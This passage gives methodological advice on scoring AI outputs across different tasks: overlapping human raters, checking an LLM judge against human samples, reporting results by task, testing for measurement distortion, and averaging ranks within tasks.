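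Several raters should score some of the same outputs, and some raters should score more than one task. Exam boards and the Swiss language project have long used this overlap to estimate how strict each rater is, so good evidence supports this step. If an LLM judge does most of the scoring, people should score a random sample from each task. If the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 200 outputs per task are enough to estimate how much the judge's strictness changes between tasks to within about 0.2 points, at 95% confidence. With 50 outputs per task, the margin is about 0.4 points, which is too wide for most comparisons. Even a large sample can't reveal strictness that the judge and the people share.

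The evaluator should then publish the scores for each task separately, along with the number of outputs, the share that received the top score, and how well people agreed. Reporting by task is the safest step because it doesn't require the tasks to be comparable. An average across tasks can hide large differences. In RAND's results with GPT-4.1, breaking the rubric into subcriteria made almost no difference on essays but more than doubled the error on harmful requests.

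Before combining tasks into one score, the evaluator should decide how large a distortion would matter, then check for one that large using tests of differential functioning and outputs with known faults. If only some dimensions mean the same thing across tasks (partial invariance), the raw average is still distorted. Tests of differential functioning are well established for exams and surveys but largely untried on rubric scores across very different AI tasks, so passing them is weaker evidence here than it would be for an exam.

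If the test fails and the evaluator still needs a single ranking, they can rank the systems within each task and average the ranks, using weights announced in advance. This removes differences in severity between tasks. It also discards the size of each lead, and a system's average rank can change when someone adds or removes a competitor. The average ranks show which systems usually do better, but not whether any system writes better poems than legal answers.
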